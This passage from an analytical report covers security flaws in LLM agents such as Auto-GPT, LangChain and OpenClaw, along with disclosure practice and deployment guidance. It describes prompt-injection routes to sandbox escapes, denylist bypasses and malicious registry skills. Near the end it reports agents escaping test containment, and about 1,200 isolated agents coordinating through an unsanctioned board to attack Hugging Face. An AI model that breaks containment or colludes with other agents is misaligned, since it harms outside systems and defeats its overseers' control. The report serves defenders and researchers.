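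Nobody knows how many people ran OpenClaw or Auto-GPT, but OpenClaw's takeover flaw almost certainly exposed more people than Auto-GPT's escapes did. The takeover flaw affected ordinary local installations of every version before the fix. Auto-GPT's first escape required a particular start-up file, and the second affected two versions that were current for nine days.

### Malware in the skill registry

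OpenClaw's users can add skills, which are folders of written instructions, often with code, that teach the agent a new task. Many come from ClawHub, the project's public registry. A skill has the same access to the user's accounts and files as the agent. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* warned that malicious instructions in a skill would enter the assistant's memory without filtering or human review.

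Many of the first malicious skills were cruder than that. VPNCentral's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills* describes an audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, which the company Koi Security published on 1 February. Koi classified 341 of them, about 12%, as malicious. These skills typically looked useful but told users that they first had to download an archive or run a script from another website. The attack needed no prompt injection because users installed the malware themselves.

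Koi linked 335 of the 341 skills to a single campaign, so the high percentage mostly shows how easily one group could flood a poorly protected registry. It doesn't show how many people installed the skills. VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, also found "hundreds" of skills with malicious characteristics among more than 3,016, but that count includes some that were merely badly written, so it doesn't confirm Koi's figure.

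OpenClaw announced a partnership with VirusTotal on 7 February (OneClickClaw, *Managed AI Hosting Just Got a Security Upgrade*, 2026). According to OpenClaw, VirusTotal checks each new skill against known malware and has Google's Gemini model summarise what the skill's code does. ClawHub approves skills that Gemini classifies as harmless, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones. It rescans skills daily in case they change.

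The announcement said this was "not a silver bullet", because an instruction in plain English doesn't look like a virus. Gemini may detect such an instruction, but it is also a language model reading an attacker's text, so it has the same weakness as the agent it is supposed to protect.

The scans also wrongly flagged many harmless skills. In one month in spring, the team closed more than 700 moderation issues on ClawHub, about 460 of them appeals from authors against such flags. Malware still got through. *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported new cases on 25 June, including two programs that steal information from Macs.

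OpenClaw has since added scanners from NVIDIA and Tencent, according to summaries on OpenClaw's blog. NVIDIA's scanner looks for hidden instructions, and each skill now comes with a card that describes its origin and purpose. These checks protect people who install through ClawHub, but users can still install add-ons from GitHub or from a file someone sends them.

### From asking first to running freely

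In early February, OpenClaw asked for approval before it ran any command that was not on an allowlist, and the security programme listed this among its secure defaults. By April the developers had reversed this default, and OpenClaw's documentation page *Exec approvals* said that running commands on the user's computer without approval was "now the default host behavior". The developers call this setting YOLO ("you only live once") mode. It closely resembles Auto-GPT's continuous mode, except that users had to turn continuous mode on themselves.

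The security guidance from May calls the default "intentional UX [user experience], not a vulnerability by itself". It assumes that a single trusted person controls the agent, and recommends stricter settings where that isn't the case. In late November 2026, OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* still listed the same default.

The developers had a good reason to be dissatisfied with the approval prompts. In their security roadmap, dated 15 May in Zhang's (2026) *OpenClaw Details New Security Upgrades Amid Controversy*, they said that prompts arrived faster than anyone could read them and that users turned them off after a few minutes. This agrees with Anthropic's experiment on approval prompts, but it is an argument for asking less often. The developers drew the same conclusion in the roadmap, where they aimed for prompts that "mean something". They have since added an opt-in automatic mode that lets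 a reviewer approve low-risk commands and pass uncertain ones to a person.

A strong sandbox could have made up for the missing prompts, but OpenClaw's sandbox is also optional, and version 2.0, released on 30 August 2026, still left it off by default. In 2023, Auto-GPT by default ran the model's Python code in a container and asked the user for approval before each command. A new OpenClaw user in late 2026 has to change the settings to get either protection.

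A personal assistant is harder to isolate than a research agent. Auto-GPT could write a report in an empty container, but an assistant needs access to someone's photos and messages to tidy or answer them. Users complained when OpenClaw's maintainers tightened limits on which folders the agent could use, according to GitHub. Steinberger described balancing convenience and safe defaults as "a hard game".

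People who want more isolation can add it with separate software. NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026) describes NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw in a sandbox that limits its access to files and the network. NemoClaw blocks connections to sites that are not on an approved list, and the operator can decide whether to allow them. The default list includes services the agent needs, such as Telegram and GitHub. Attackers can have accounts on those services too, so the list reduces the ways to steal data but does not eliminate them.

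The defaults also affect what counts as a flaw. Under OpenClaw's guidance, maintainers usually close reports of prompt injection unless the attack gets past a login, a sandbox or some other defined limit. If the agent may run any command without asking and has no sandbox, a malicious web page that makes it run one crosses no such limit. Positive Security's main finding about Auto-GPT would therefore probably not count as a vulnerability in OpenClaw under its default settings.

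The maintainers used a similar argument against *Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 paper in which 20 researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and caused serious failures. Steinberger objected that the researchers had disabled the agents' protections, given them broad shell access and used no sandbox, then presented the results as normal. He also objected, fairly, that OpenClaw is designed for one trusted person, not for a group that includes attackers. His first objection is weaker now that OpenClaw runs commands without approval or a sandbox by default.

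### Thirteen hundred reports in under four months

OpenClaw received far more security reports than any project of the 2023 boom could have handled. Between 10 January and 30 April 2026, it received 1,309 through its GitHub page. The maintainers published 535 of them as advisories and closed 746 as invalid. Of the 109 reports marked critical, they published 14 and closed 95. In his talk *State of the Claw*, given when the total was 1,142, Steinberger put the average at 16.6 a day. The average for the whole period was about 12 a day, so reports had become less frequent after the talk.

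Steinberger blames the invalid reports partly on AI tools and partly on researchers who want a famous project on their CVs. Some of the reports he cites are plainly mistaken, such as a complaint that someone who already has the login token can use it. Whether others are valid depends on how the project defines a flaw. A report that the agent runs commands is invalid because running commands is its purpose, but a user could still lose data that way. So from a user's point of view, not all of the 57% of reports that the maintainers rejected were false alarms.

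Several of the valid reports described mistakes also seen in 2023. GitLab lists a flaw that let a skill's installer write files outside its intended folder, much like Auto-GPT's second escape. Another flaw was in an allowlist that checked a command before the shell expanded it into its final form, which is related to the weakness in Auto-GPT's denylist.

The developers tried to fix these mistakes throughout the code. They moved their checks on file paths into a shared library, as Auto-GPT's developers had done in version 0.4.5, and offered it to add-on developers. They began to examine the programs hidden inside a longer command, not just its first word. They also used earlier reports to write 148 search rules that automatically check proposed changes for the same errors. This is close to what Dong and colleagues recommended when they found similar flaws recurring across projects.

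Request forgery needed a different approach because an agent constantly fetches addresses that a stranger may have supplied, and an address that looks safe when checked can lead somewhere else a moment later. OpenClaw's developers therefore built a tool that sends the agent's traffic through a separate server, which can block internal addresses as the connection is made. AutoGPT's developers repeatedly had to repair a filter that checked addresses in advance. According to the OpenClaw roadmap, some kinds of traffic can bypass the new tool too.

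The project also set up the kind of security team that Auto-GPT had lacked. By 7 February it had appointed Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, as lead security adviser. It published an email address for security reports, promised to answer critical ones within 24 hours, and aimed to fix them within seven days. Tencent later contributed full-time maintainers, and Steinberger now shares release work with a foundation employee.

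In September, the security company Trail of Bits completed an audit of OpenClaw under an OpenAI programme. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the project's own account, reports 24 confirmed flaws, two of high severity and none critical. The developers fixed the flaws that needed action, both in version 2026.8.1 and in a long-term release for users who want fewer changes. In one recurring problem, permissions did not carry over correctly between the steps of a task. In another, a running agent could keep using access that its owner had withdrawn.

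An audit by an outside company is better evidence than the falling number of reports, which could also mean that researchers had lost interest. But the audit was not entirely independent, because OpenAI arranged it, supports the foundation and employs Steinberger. The auditors were also looking for mistakes in the code, so they would not necessarily have counted the lack of approval prompts, which is deliberate, as a flaw.

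### Employers and governments

OpenClaw advises companies to run a shared agent on a dedicated computer, virtual machine or container, with its own accounts, and to keep personal accounts and passwords off it. Steinberger mentions "the Mac Mini on your desk" as a typical set-up for individuals. A separate machine protects the files on the user's main computer, but not a mailbox or chat account connected to the agent.

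The University of Toronto warned its staff and students about the takeover flaw and told them which version fixed it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw to a virus in February, but by May the company was testing a product based on it. According to OpenClaw's blog, Microsoft Autopilot is built on OpenClaw, and Microsoft's developers contribute to the project. Steinberger says that many of OpenClaw's security improvements protect against threats that arise when several people share an agent, which most individual users never face. He made them because companies had begun to use OpenClaw for real work.

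The Chinese government took the firmest position. In March 2026 it restricted the use of OpenClaw on office computers at state agencies, state-owned companies and banks, citing the risk that the agent would leak data or delete it without authorisation. Several local governments in China also announced support for businesses built around the agent. A government can reasonably keep experimental software away from bank records and still let companies develop it.

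### What users agreed to

Many people defend OpenClaw by saying its users knew it was experimental, and the early warnings support them. On 12 January, before most users had arrived, OpenClaw's *Security* (2026) called running an agent with shell access "spicy", described the program as "both a product and an experiment" and said that no set-up was perfectly secure. One maintainer warned on Discord that the project was far too dangerous for anyone who didn't understand the command line. These warnings were clearer than the legal disclaimer in Auto-GPT's README, and Steinberger is right that "people used it anyway".

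Adults may take risks with their own computers, and many found the agent useful enough to justify the risk. The complaints about tighter restrictions suggest that some users preferred a more capable agent to the safer one the maintainers offered. If developers had to remove every serious risk before publishing, hobbyists could hardly release an agent at all.

This argument is strongest for the dangers that the warnings described, such as an agent misunderstanding a request and deleting the wrong files. It is weaker for the takeover flaw, because a user who accepted that the agent might make mistakes had not agreed to let a stranger take control through a link, and could not have weighed a flaw that nobody had yet reported. The project was also inconsistent about the risks. Its security programme page said OpenClaw was safe "with proper configuration" and that dangerous commands needed approval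 by default. After that default changed, readers who relied on the page would have been wrong about one of their main protections.

Other people also bear some of the risk. Someone who sends a friend a private message has not agreed to let the friend's agent read it, and a company's customers may not know that an agent handles their data. AISLE, a company that uses AI to find software flaws, argues that trust in these agents has grown much faster than scrutiny of them. The company has a commercial interest in more scrutiny, but events in early 2026 support its claim. Thousands of people had installed OpenClaw before the first major flaw became public.

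OpenClaw's users have also changed. In January, installing it took some technical skill, and the warnings were written for people with that skill. By autumn the project offered a simple Mac installer, an enterprise edition and help for small businesses, with a family pest control company as its example. Such a business may gain a lot from an assistant that answers messages and arranges appointments, but its owner is much less likely than an early user to read the documentation page explaining why the agent no longer asks before running a command.

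## How the flaws, the fixes and the disclosures compare

By 2026 OpenClaw had a security team and full-time maintainers, which Auto-GPT had lacked in 2023. But attackers could bypass the restrictions on both agents in a similar way, by changing the settings that should have enforced them. The table compares eleven of the main flaws from 2023 to 2026.

| Flaw | Found by | First report | Fix released | Public notice | Kind of fix | Known attacks |
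|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain math chain: code execution | GitHub contributors, NVIDIA | 30 January 2023 | Version 0.0.141 | Same day; CVE on 5 April 2023 | Repaired code | None |
| LangChain SQLDatabaseChain: SQL injection | NVIDIA | 20 April 2023 | Late July 2023 | 6 July 2023 | Relabelling | None |
| LangChain PALChain: denylist bypass | Unit 42 | 1 September 2023 | By 9 October 2023 | 9 October 2023 | Warning, repaired code | None |
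| Auto-GPT start-up file: sandbox escape | Positive Security | 14 June 2023 | 28 June 2023 | 29 June 2023 | Isolation | None |
| Auto-GPT file names: sandbox escape | Positive Security | 20 June 2023 | 28 June 2023 | 29 June 2023 | Repaired code | None |
| Auto-GPT console messages: spoofing | Positive Security | 14 June 2023 | 28 June 2023 | 29 June 2023 | Repaired code | None |
| Auto-GPT web pages: prompt injection | Positive Security | 14 June 2023 | None | 29 June 2023 | Warning | None |
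| Auto-GPT shell commands: denylist bypass | Positive Security | 20 June 2023 | 2024, then bypassed | 29 June 2023 | Warning, repaired code | None |
| Langflow code check: code execution | Liu and colleagues, later Horizon3.ai | Probably 2023; again on 22 February 2025 | 31 March 2025 | 7 April 2025 | Repaired code | By May 2025 |
| SuperAGI templates: code execution | A researcher on huntr | By 2 October 2024 | None | 20 March 2025 | None | None |
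| OpenClaw login token: takeover | depthfirst and another researcher | Late January 2026 | About 29 January 2026 | 1 February 2026 | Repaired code | None |

Nine of the eleven flaws could help an attacker run code or commands. This partly reflects what agents are for, but researchers also look for such flaws first because they do the most damage.

### Sixty-five days and fourteen days

LangChain's math-chain flaw became public on 30 January 2023 and received its CVE record 65 days later. Auto-GPT's developers released a repaired version 14 days after Positive Security's first report. These intervals aren't directly comparable, because the first ends with a public record and the second with a fix. The time from first report to CVE record was 65 days for the math-chain flaw and 29 days for the flaw involving Auto-GPT's start-up file.

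Most of the 65 days passed before NVIDIA requested a CVE number. Someone has to request a CVE record, because describing a flaw on GitHub doesn't create one, and apparently nobody made that request for two months.

Auto-GPT's users were also safer while they waited for a fix, because Positive Security kept the flaws private until one was available. With LangChain, anyone could read how to attack the math chain throughout the 65 days. The repair probably took even longer than that, since it arrived in version 0.0.141 and MITRE's record covers versions only up to 0.0.131. But Auto-GPT users who relied on a security scanner were also at risk, because working demonstration code was public for 14 days before the CVE records appeared.

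Flaws in ordinary software also often become public before they are fixed. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of 698 Python packages, in which more than half of the flaws had no fix when they were disclosed. The share is similar for the eleven flaws in the table, at least five of which had a fix by then.

The agent flaws surfaced faster than those in the Python study, which often took more than three years to come to light. Positive Security reported Auto-GPT's file-name flaw one day after the release that introduced it. Auto-GPT's fame probably explains much of the difference, since researchers were already examining it closely.

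### Which fixes held

Code fixes lasted when developers removed the dangerous operation or blocked it where it took effect. Auto-GPT's developers stripped control codes from console messages and checked file paths in shared code, and neither fix has a known bypass. Langflow's developers first required a login for their code check, which did not stop later attacks. They ended the problem only when they stopped executing the code they were checking.

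Denylists did worst. Attackers could get around PALChain's list even after LangChain extended it, and they could also get around Auto-GPT's list of forbidden shell commands.

The math chain falls in between. Replacing Python's exec function with a calculator library closed the original attack route, but OSV's *CVE-2023-39631* (2023) describes a new one through that library in version 0.0.245.

*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* gives an example of why it matters where a flaw is fixed. In LlamaIndex, a database query written by a model could create files on the server. An AI repair agent tried to fix this by blocking dangerous keywords, but its filter also rejected harmless queries that contained those words. LlamaIndex's developers instead made the database itself block the action, which left ordinary queries working.

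Isolation worked for Auto-GPT. Making the start-up file read-only closed the escape, and Liu and colleagues later found no route to code execution that got past the separate container.

Relabelling only moved the code, so developers who used it were as exposed as before. *remove CVEs* (Chase, 2023) nevertheless listed four vulnerability records under the heading "Vulnerabilities this addresses".

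A warning leaves the flaw in place and works only if people read it. Two CVE records confirmed a year later that Positive Security was right to advise against relying on Auto-GPT's command lists. SuperAGI's developers gave users neither a fix nor a warning.

About a fifth of the advisories that Shifat and colleagues collected had no fix at the time, so SuperAGI is an extreme case but not a rare one.

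### Three larger samples

Eleven well-known flaws can't show what is typical, because famous projects and unusual attacks get the most attention. Three studies of larger samples examine how much of the problem is new.

Shifat and colleagues searched GitHub's advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for terms related to language models, such as model and framework names. They found 295 advisories covering 133 packages. Of these packages, 84 existed mainly to run or connect language models, 16 often supported such systems, and 33 had little to do with them.

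The researchers then counted weakness types using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard catalogue of programming mistakes. Code injection was the most common, with 24 cases, followed by command injection and unsafe loading of stored data, with 22 each. They found no weakness type specific to language models.

They also labelled 100 of the advisories by hand, using a list of ten risks for language-model applications from the security organisation OWASP. An advisory could have several labels. The most common was "supply chain", with 44 cases, but this label isn't specific to models, because a flaw in any library is a supply-chain problem for the developers who build on it.

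Two other labels are more informative. Twenty advisories involved "excessive agency", meaning a program gives its model too much freedom or access, and 18 involved prompt injection. Ten had both labels, a combination that resembles the attack on Auto-GPT.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*, started from popular projects instead of advisories. They chose projects with more than 1,000 GitHub stars, recent updates and more than 30 issues, and found 529 disclosed flaws in 77 of them. They classified 431 (81.5%) as ordinary flaws, such as path traversal, injection or missing access checks, and the other 98 (18.5%) as specific to language models.

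That 18.5% is a generous estimate of what is new. More than half of the 98 flaws concerned the loading of model files, prompt templates and other resources, and 28 of those came from unsafe file formats that could run code before the model produced any output. Only 24 of the 529 flaws (4.5%) occurred because a program trusted the model's output, as LangChain's math chain did. Eleven of the 24 led to code or command injection and five to SQL injection.

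*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* applies the strictest test, which is whether the attack needs the model to do something. The researchers gathered 2,888 records for 230 components listed on the bounty site huntr. Five of the researchers reconstructed the attacks by hand and kept 116 flaws related to language models. The attack needed the model in 41 of these.

| Study | Sample | Flaws in which the model's behaviour mattered |
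|---|---|---|
| Shifat and colleagues | 100 hand-labelled advisories, drawn from 260 | 18 involved prompt injection |
| Wang and colleagues | 529 flaws in 77 popular projects | 24 (4.5%) came from trusting the model's output |
| *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* | 116 flaws, selected from 2,888 records | 41 needed the model (35% of the 116, 1.4% of all records) |

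The percentages differ so much mainly because the researchers started from different sets of software. The 2,888 records cover many general machine-learning tools, which may not involve a language model. For agents alone, the share that depends on the model is probably higher than 4.5%, since agents act on a model's output. Eight of the eleven flaws in the first table depend on the model, though researchers had often looked specifically for such flaws.

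Flaws that need the model tend to be severe. Scorers rated 21 of the 41 as critical. That share is higher than for the other flaws in language-model software, by 15.5 percentage points according to the paper's abstract and 28.8 according to its main text. The difference is not surprising, because in 20 of the 41 cases a program ran code or expressions that the model had written, and code execution usually scores near the top of the scale.

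### An old weakness with a new way in

The programming mistakes are thus mostly old ones, and the model often gives attackers another way to reach them. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) argue in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* that the model usually carries an attacker's influence to a component that trusts its output, rather than creating the weakness itself.

To test this, they built a web application with a request-forgery flaw and tried five attack scenarios on seven models. The attacks succeeded much more easily on some models than on others, although the application was the same. A more resistant model can therefore lower the risk, but the flaw stays in the application. The researchers present request forgery through a model as a scenario they constructed by analogy, but NVIDIA had already demonstrated it in LangChain's APIChain in 2023.

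Scholars have not always known how to classify such attacks. *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023) lists remote code execution among the threats that are not inherent to AI, but its main example is Liu and colleagues' scan, in which the attacks used prompt injection. Both descriptions are accurate, since the server ran code it should not have, and the attacker delivered that code by prompting a model.

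The flaw in Langflow's code check, the only one in the first table known to have been attacked, did not involve a model. One project is little evidence of what attackers prefer, but anyone protecting an agent should fix ordinary server flaws as urgently as prompt injection.

Many owners of affected services have not fixed these flaws. Wang and colleagues took 233 flaws that an attacker could exploit remotely and used an internet search engine to look for the affected software. The search engine listed 353,211 addresses, of which 63,243 responded. The researchers compared version numbers with the vulnerability records and concluded that 28,870 of the responding services (45.6%) had at least one of the flaws.

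Ollama (which runs models on a user's own hardware), Open WebUI (a chat interface) and Dify (a tool for building applications) accounted for 91.6% of those services. The result has little bearing on agents like Auto-GPT, which did not run as public servers. It is also impossible to tell from a version number whether a login or firewall would have stopped an attack, so fewer than 45.6% may have been open to attack. Even so, thousands of owners were running versions with published flaws.

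### What CVE records leave out

Readers of a CVE record usually want to know whether a stranger could reach the flaw in their own installation. For software built on language models, that often depends on whose text the model reads, but many records don't mention the model. GitLab's *CVE-2023-36095* (2023) identifies the vulnerable PALChain function and Python's exec method, but not the prompt injection through which a user's question could reach them. For a similar flaw, OSV lists only two function names.

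The math chain is an exception, because OSV's *GHSA-fprp-p869-w6q2* (2023) describes the attack as prompt injection. However, its standard labels are the general ones for injection and code injection, according to CIRCL's copy of the same advisory, *GHSA-fprp-p869-w6q2* (2023). A search by label therefore returns the math chain together with many flaws that have nothing to do with a model.

OSV shows that GitHub scored the flaw in Auto-GPT's start-up file as a local attack by someone who already had limited access to the machine. That correctly describes the escape from the container, which begins with malicious code already inside it. But Positive Security got its code into the container through a web page. A hobbyist who saw the word "local" could reasonably, but wrongly, have concluded that strangers on the internet were no threat.

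GitHub also labelled both of Auto-GPT's sandbox escapes as code injection. One escape relied on a missing write protection and the other on an unchecked file name, a mistake that the standard catalogue of software weaknesses lists separately as path traversal. The prompt injection that made both escapes possible has no CVE number.

GitHub's advisories have fields for the package, the severity and the fixed version, but none for the model's part in an attack, so Shifat and colleagues had to review all 133 packages by hand. They recommend using the CWE list to classify the mistake in the code and the OWASP list to classify how an attacker reaches it.

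This would help, but it would also require more work and judgement from the people who write advisories. Shifat and colleagues' two annotators agreed well but not perfectly, even though they had time to study each case.

### Two scores for one flaw

Severity scores are less precise than they look. The flaw in Auto-GPT's start-up file has two, 8.1 from GitHub and 8.8 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Unlike the database's analysts, GitHub assumed that an attack required the user to do something. It also expected only limited disruption to the system, while the analysts thought the disruption could be severe.

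Nearly all of the disagreement over the CVSS score comes from whether the attack requires user action. Changing only that answer raises GitHub's score from 8.1 to 8.7, and also changing the answer about disruption adds the last 0.1.

GitHub was right on that point, because the escape took effect only when the user restarted Auto-GPT. But the database's analysts were right about disruption, since an attacker who controls a computer can also shut it down. Combining the two answers gives a score of 8.2.

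The difference matters little here because all of these scores count as high. It matters more near the boundary between two ratings. GitHub scored the faked console messages 3.1, which counts as low, while the database scored them 4.3, which counts as medium, so a company that ignores low-severity flaws would ignore this one if it used GitHub's score. The gap was wider for LangChain's SQL flaw, which scored 7.5 or 9.8.

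Owners can settle such questions for their own installations. The SQL flaw, for example, deserved the lower score if the database account could only read data, and the higher score if it could also write.

### Flaw or feature

Scorers agree that there is a flaw, but developers of software that runs model-written code often dispute even that. In July 2023, LangChain listed having a model "write and then execute code" among the framework's intended uses. NVIDIA's researchers thought the vulnerable chains existed largely to demonstrate what LangChain could do. From this point of view, PALChain no more warrants a CVE than Python does, since both run whatever program they receive.

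*Impact of remote-code execution vulnerability in LangChain* took a middle position, calling the math chain's behaviour a vulnerability but directing its advice to the programmers who decide which users can reach the chain.

NVIDIA recommended treating a model's output as if everyone whose text went into the prompt controlled it, and running each resulting action with the permissions of the least trusted of them. This principle helps separate flaws from features. Running code with the owner's permissions is a feature if the owner wrote the whole prompt, but a flaw if the prompt also contains a stranger's question or web page, because the code then gives the stranger the owner's access.

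This principle is hard for a framework's developers to apply, because they don't know who will write the prompts in other people's applications. The maintainers of LangChain and OpenClaw now mostly ask whether an attack crosses a boundary that they promised their software would enforce. By that standard, the math chain was flawed because it was offered for arithmetic but ran any program, and PALChain was flawed because its check for dangerous functions missed some. This clear standard lets maintainers decide quickly which reports require a fix.

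The weakness of this standard is that a project can reduce its number of flaws by promising less. Auto-GPT received two CVE numbers for isolation failures, and an agent with no sandbox would have received neither. When OpenClaw's developers stopped requiring approval for commands by default, the risk to users rose, but some previously valid reports no longer described a broken promise. Maintainers can sensibly use this standard to sort reports, but users who compare agents by their CVE counts may choose the one with the fewest protections.

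### More reports than maintainers can easily handle

Disagreement about what counts as a flaw causes more trouble when there are many reports to assess. Auto-GPT's maintainers dealt with five problems in June 2023, while OpenClaw's maintainers received about 1,300 reports in under four months of 2026. Reporters' severity ratings were little help in deciding what to read first, since the maintainers closed most of the reports marked critical.

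AI tools account for part of this increase. Steinberger blamed them for some of OpenClaw's invalid reports, and the Apache Software Foundation found that most of the reports it received involved a language model. Huntr closed its programme partly to spare maintainers the work of judging reports.

The tools also find real flaws, including the one that exposed OpenClaw's login tokens. Some, such as AgentFuzz, report a flaw only after triggering it in a running agent, which gives maintainers much less reason to complain about the reports.

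The organisations that number and check vulnerability records also have more work. Langflow had five CVEs in June 2025 according to one tracking site, and 185 by 2026 according to another. Differences in how the sites count can't explain most of that growth. The totals don't separate flaws found by AI tools from those found by people, so the share due to AI is uncertain. Delays in GitHub's review of advisories can also hold back warnings to users, according to research that Shifat and colleagues cite.

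AI could reduce maintainers' work by writing patches, but its results on this kind of flaw have been mixed. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* tested 20 combinations of repair tools and models. It counted a patch as successful only if it blocked every test attack and preserved the software's normal functions.

On average, the combinations repaired 25.8% of the 41 flaws that needed a model, about 11 percentage points less than for the other 75. The best combination repaired 22. The developers' patches for these 41 flaws were also longer, with a median of 43 changed lines compared with 14 for the others. Stronger models have come out since, so current tools would probably repair more.

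How the patches failed is a more lasting concern. Depending on the repair tool, between 27% and 44% of the failed patches kept the software working but left at least one attack possible. A maintainer who ran only the project's usual tests would have accepted them. In one case, an AI-written patch sanitized the model's output in the normal message path, but messages that took another path still reached the user's browser unchecked.

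### Flaws and attacks that nobody recorded

These comparisons cover only flaws that someone looked for, found and reported. Wang and colleagues identified 567 relevant projects, but the disclosed flaws they studied came from only 77. The other 490 may be safer, or researchers may have paid them less attention. The study also excluded projects with fewer than 1,000 stars, but small projects can have flaws too. The least popular framework in Liu and colleagues' scan had 18 stars and two flaws.

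Bounties also influenced where researchers looked. Of the 529 flaws Wang and colleagues studied, 348 came from huntr, and all 2,888 records in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* concern components on huntr's list. The two studies are therefore not independent, and both probably overrepresent the kinds of flaw that earned a bounty. Now that huntr has closed its programme, fewer CVEs may appear for some projects even if their code has not improved.

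Numbers can also change as researchers repeat them. *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* gives outdated totals from the first version of Liu and colleagues' study. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian use the newer total but mention 11 CVE numbers, while Liu and colleagues report 13.

Attacks are even harder to count than flaws. Security companies could watch attacks on Langflow because its servers were on the public internet and anyone could set up a decoy. Nobody could similarly monitor the home computers that ran Auto-GPT, or private applications built on LangChain.

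## Deployment rules for agents since 2023

Most rules for running agents are voluntary guidance from security organisations and government agencies. They mainly adapt older principles, such as least privilege, to software that chooses its own next step. The flaws reported since 2023 suggest which of these rules would have protected people.

### From excessive agency to government guidance

OWASP already covered agents in its 2023 list of risks for language-model applications. The entry on "excessive agency", *LLM08*, attributes the risk to tools and permissions that an agent's task doesn't require, and to freedom to take serious actions without a check. In its example, an assistant only has to summarise a user's email, but its plugin can also send messages, so a malicious email could make it send spam. A plugin that can only read mail would prevent this, as would a read-only login or a rule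 that the user sends every message by hand.

OWASP also advised developers to avoid open-ended functions, such as running shell commands or fetching any web address. Auto-GPT consisted largely of such functions, so its developers would have had to build a much narrower program to follow this advice.

Excessive agency rose from eighth on OWASP's 2023 list to third in the 2026 edition, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. Careless handling of a model's output, the mistake in LangChain's math chain, fell from second place to last. Its new position fits the finding by Wang and colleagues that fewer than 5% of disclosed flaws came from trusting the model's output. Such flaws are still dangerous despite the low rank, because they often let an attacker run code.

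OWASP (2025) published a separate list for agents on 9 December 2025. The announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), gives a code-execution flaw in AutoGPT as an example of one entry. Another entry covers polished explanations that lead people to approve harmful actions, a danger that AutoGPT's printed plans also posed. The announcement describes the entries as "not theoretical risks", which is too strong for AutoGPT because researchers demonstrated its flaws but nobody has documented a real attack. The list's main principle is "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* defines as giving agents only the autonomy they need for safe, limited tasks.

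Governments followed in 2026. On 1 May, CISA (2026) announced joint guidance from six cybersecurity agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published by the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC, 2026), advises organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them unrestricted access. It also suggests considering whether a repetitive task could be simplified or dropped instead of handed to an agent.

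The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published further advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. Mascellino (2026) reports in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* that this advice is provisional and that formal guidance will replace it.

In October 2026, the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA released *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, a set of ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. The practices may also apply to organisations that only use such agents. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the document the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing test sandboxes.

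More detailed US standards are still at an early stage. NIST plans to adapt its large catalogue of security controls to different kinds of AI. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists single agents and groups of agents among the proposed uses, but NIST has so far outlined only the version for predictive AI. (US federal agencies have had to call AI "super intelligence" since an executive order in September 2026.) In November, NIST (2026) also released a draft classification of attacks on agents and defences against them, with comments open until 18 December.

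### Isolation that someone has checked

Mascellino reports that the NCSC recommends strong sandboxes for higher-risk agents and warns organisations not to rely only on protections built into the model or the agent framework. Auto-GPT is good evidence for this advice. The model readily followed a web page's instructions, but Auto-GPT's separate container kept Liu and colleagues from finding a usable route to code execution.

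ASD's ACSC and its partners say that agents should not be able to change their own privileges. Auto-GPT's first sandbox escape and OpenClaw's token flaw support this rule, because in both cases an attacker could reach the settings that were supposed to restrict the agent.

In summer 2026, AI companies found that agents under test had reached real systems outside their test environments. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, covers four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that they had acted recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. The evaluation group METR investigated the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face,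 and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

Anthropic's staff had apparently assumed that the test environment was closed, much as an Auto-GPT developer assumed in 2023 that any container would be enough. A written instruction doesn't cut off network access, and an agent that believes it is in a simulation may take risks it would otherwise avoid. Someone therefore has to test the isolation before the agent starts, for example by checking that an outside connection fails.

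NIST, NSA and CISA now recommend testing an agent's containment. They tell companies to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", and to verify the containment again before restarting an agent after an incident. In 2023 a misconfigured container was dangerous mainly if an attacker knew about it, but a capable agent may now find the mistake by itself while trying to finish its task.

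The agencies' definition of a "control incident" excludes actions caused mainly by prompt injection, because the agent is then following an attacker's instructions. This distinction is useful for studying why an agent misbehaved, but less useful for designing a sandbox, which has to contain the same action whether the agent acts on its own or follows instructions on a web page.

### Permissions, keys and network access

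The case for least privilege is strong because it doesn't depend on recognising an attack. In the experiment by Pedro and colleagues, a database account without write access stopped every attempt to delete or change data. OWASP had recommended this in 2023, along with having the database or other outside service, rather than the model, authorise actions.

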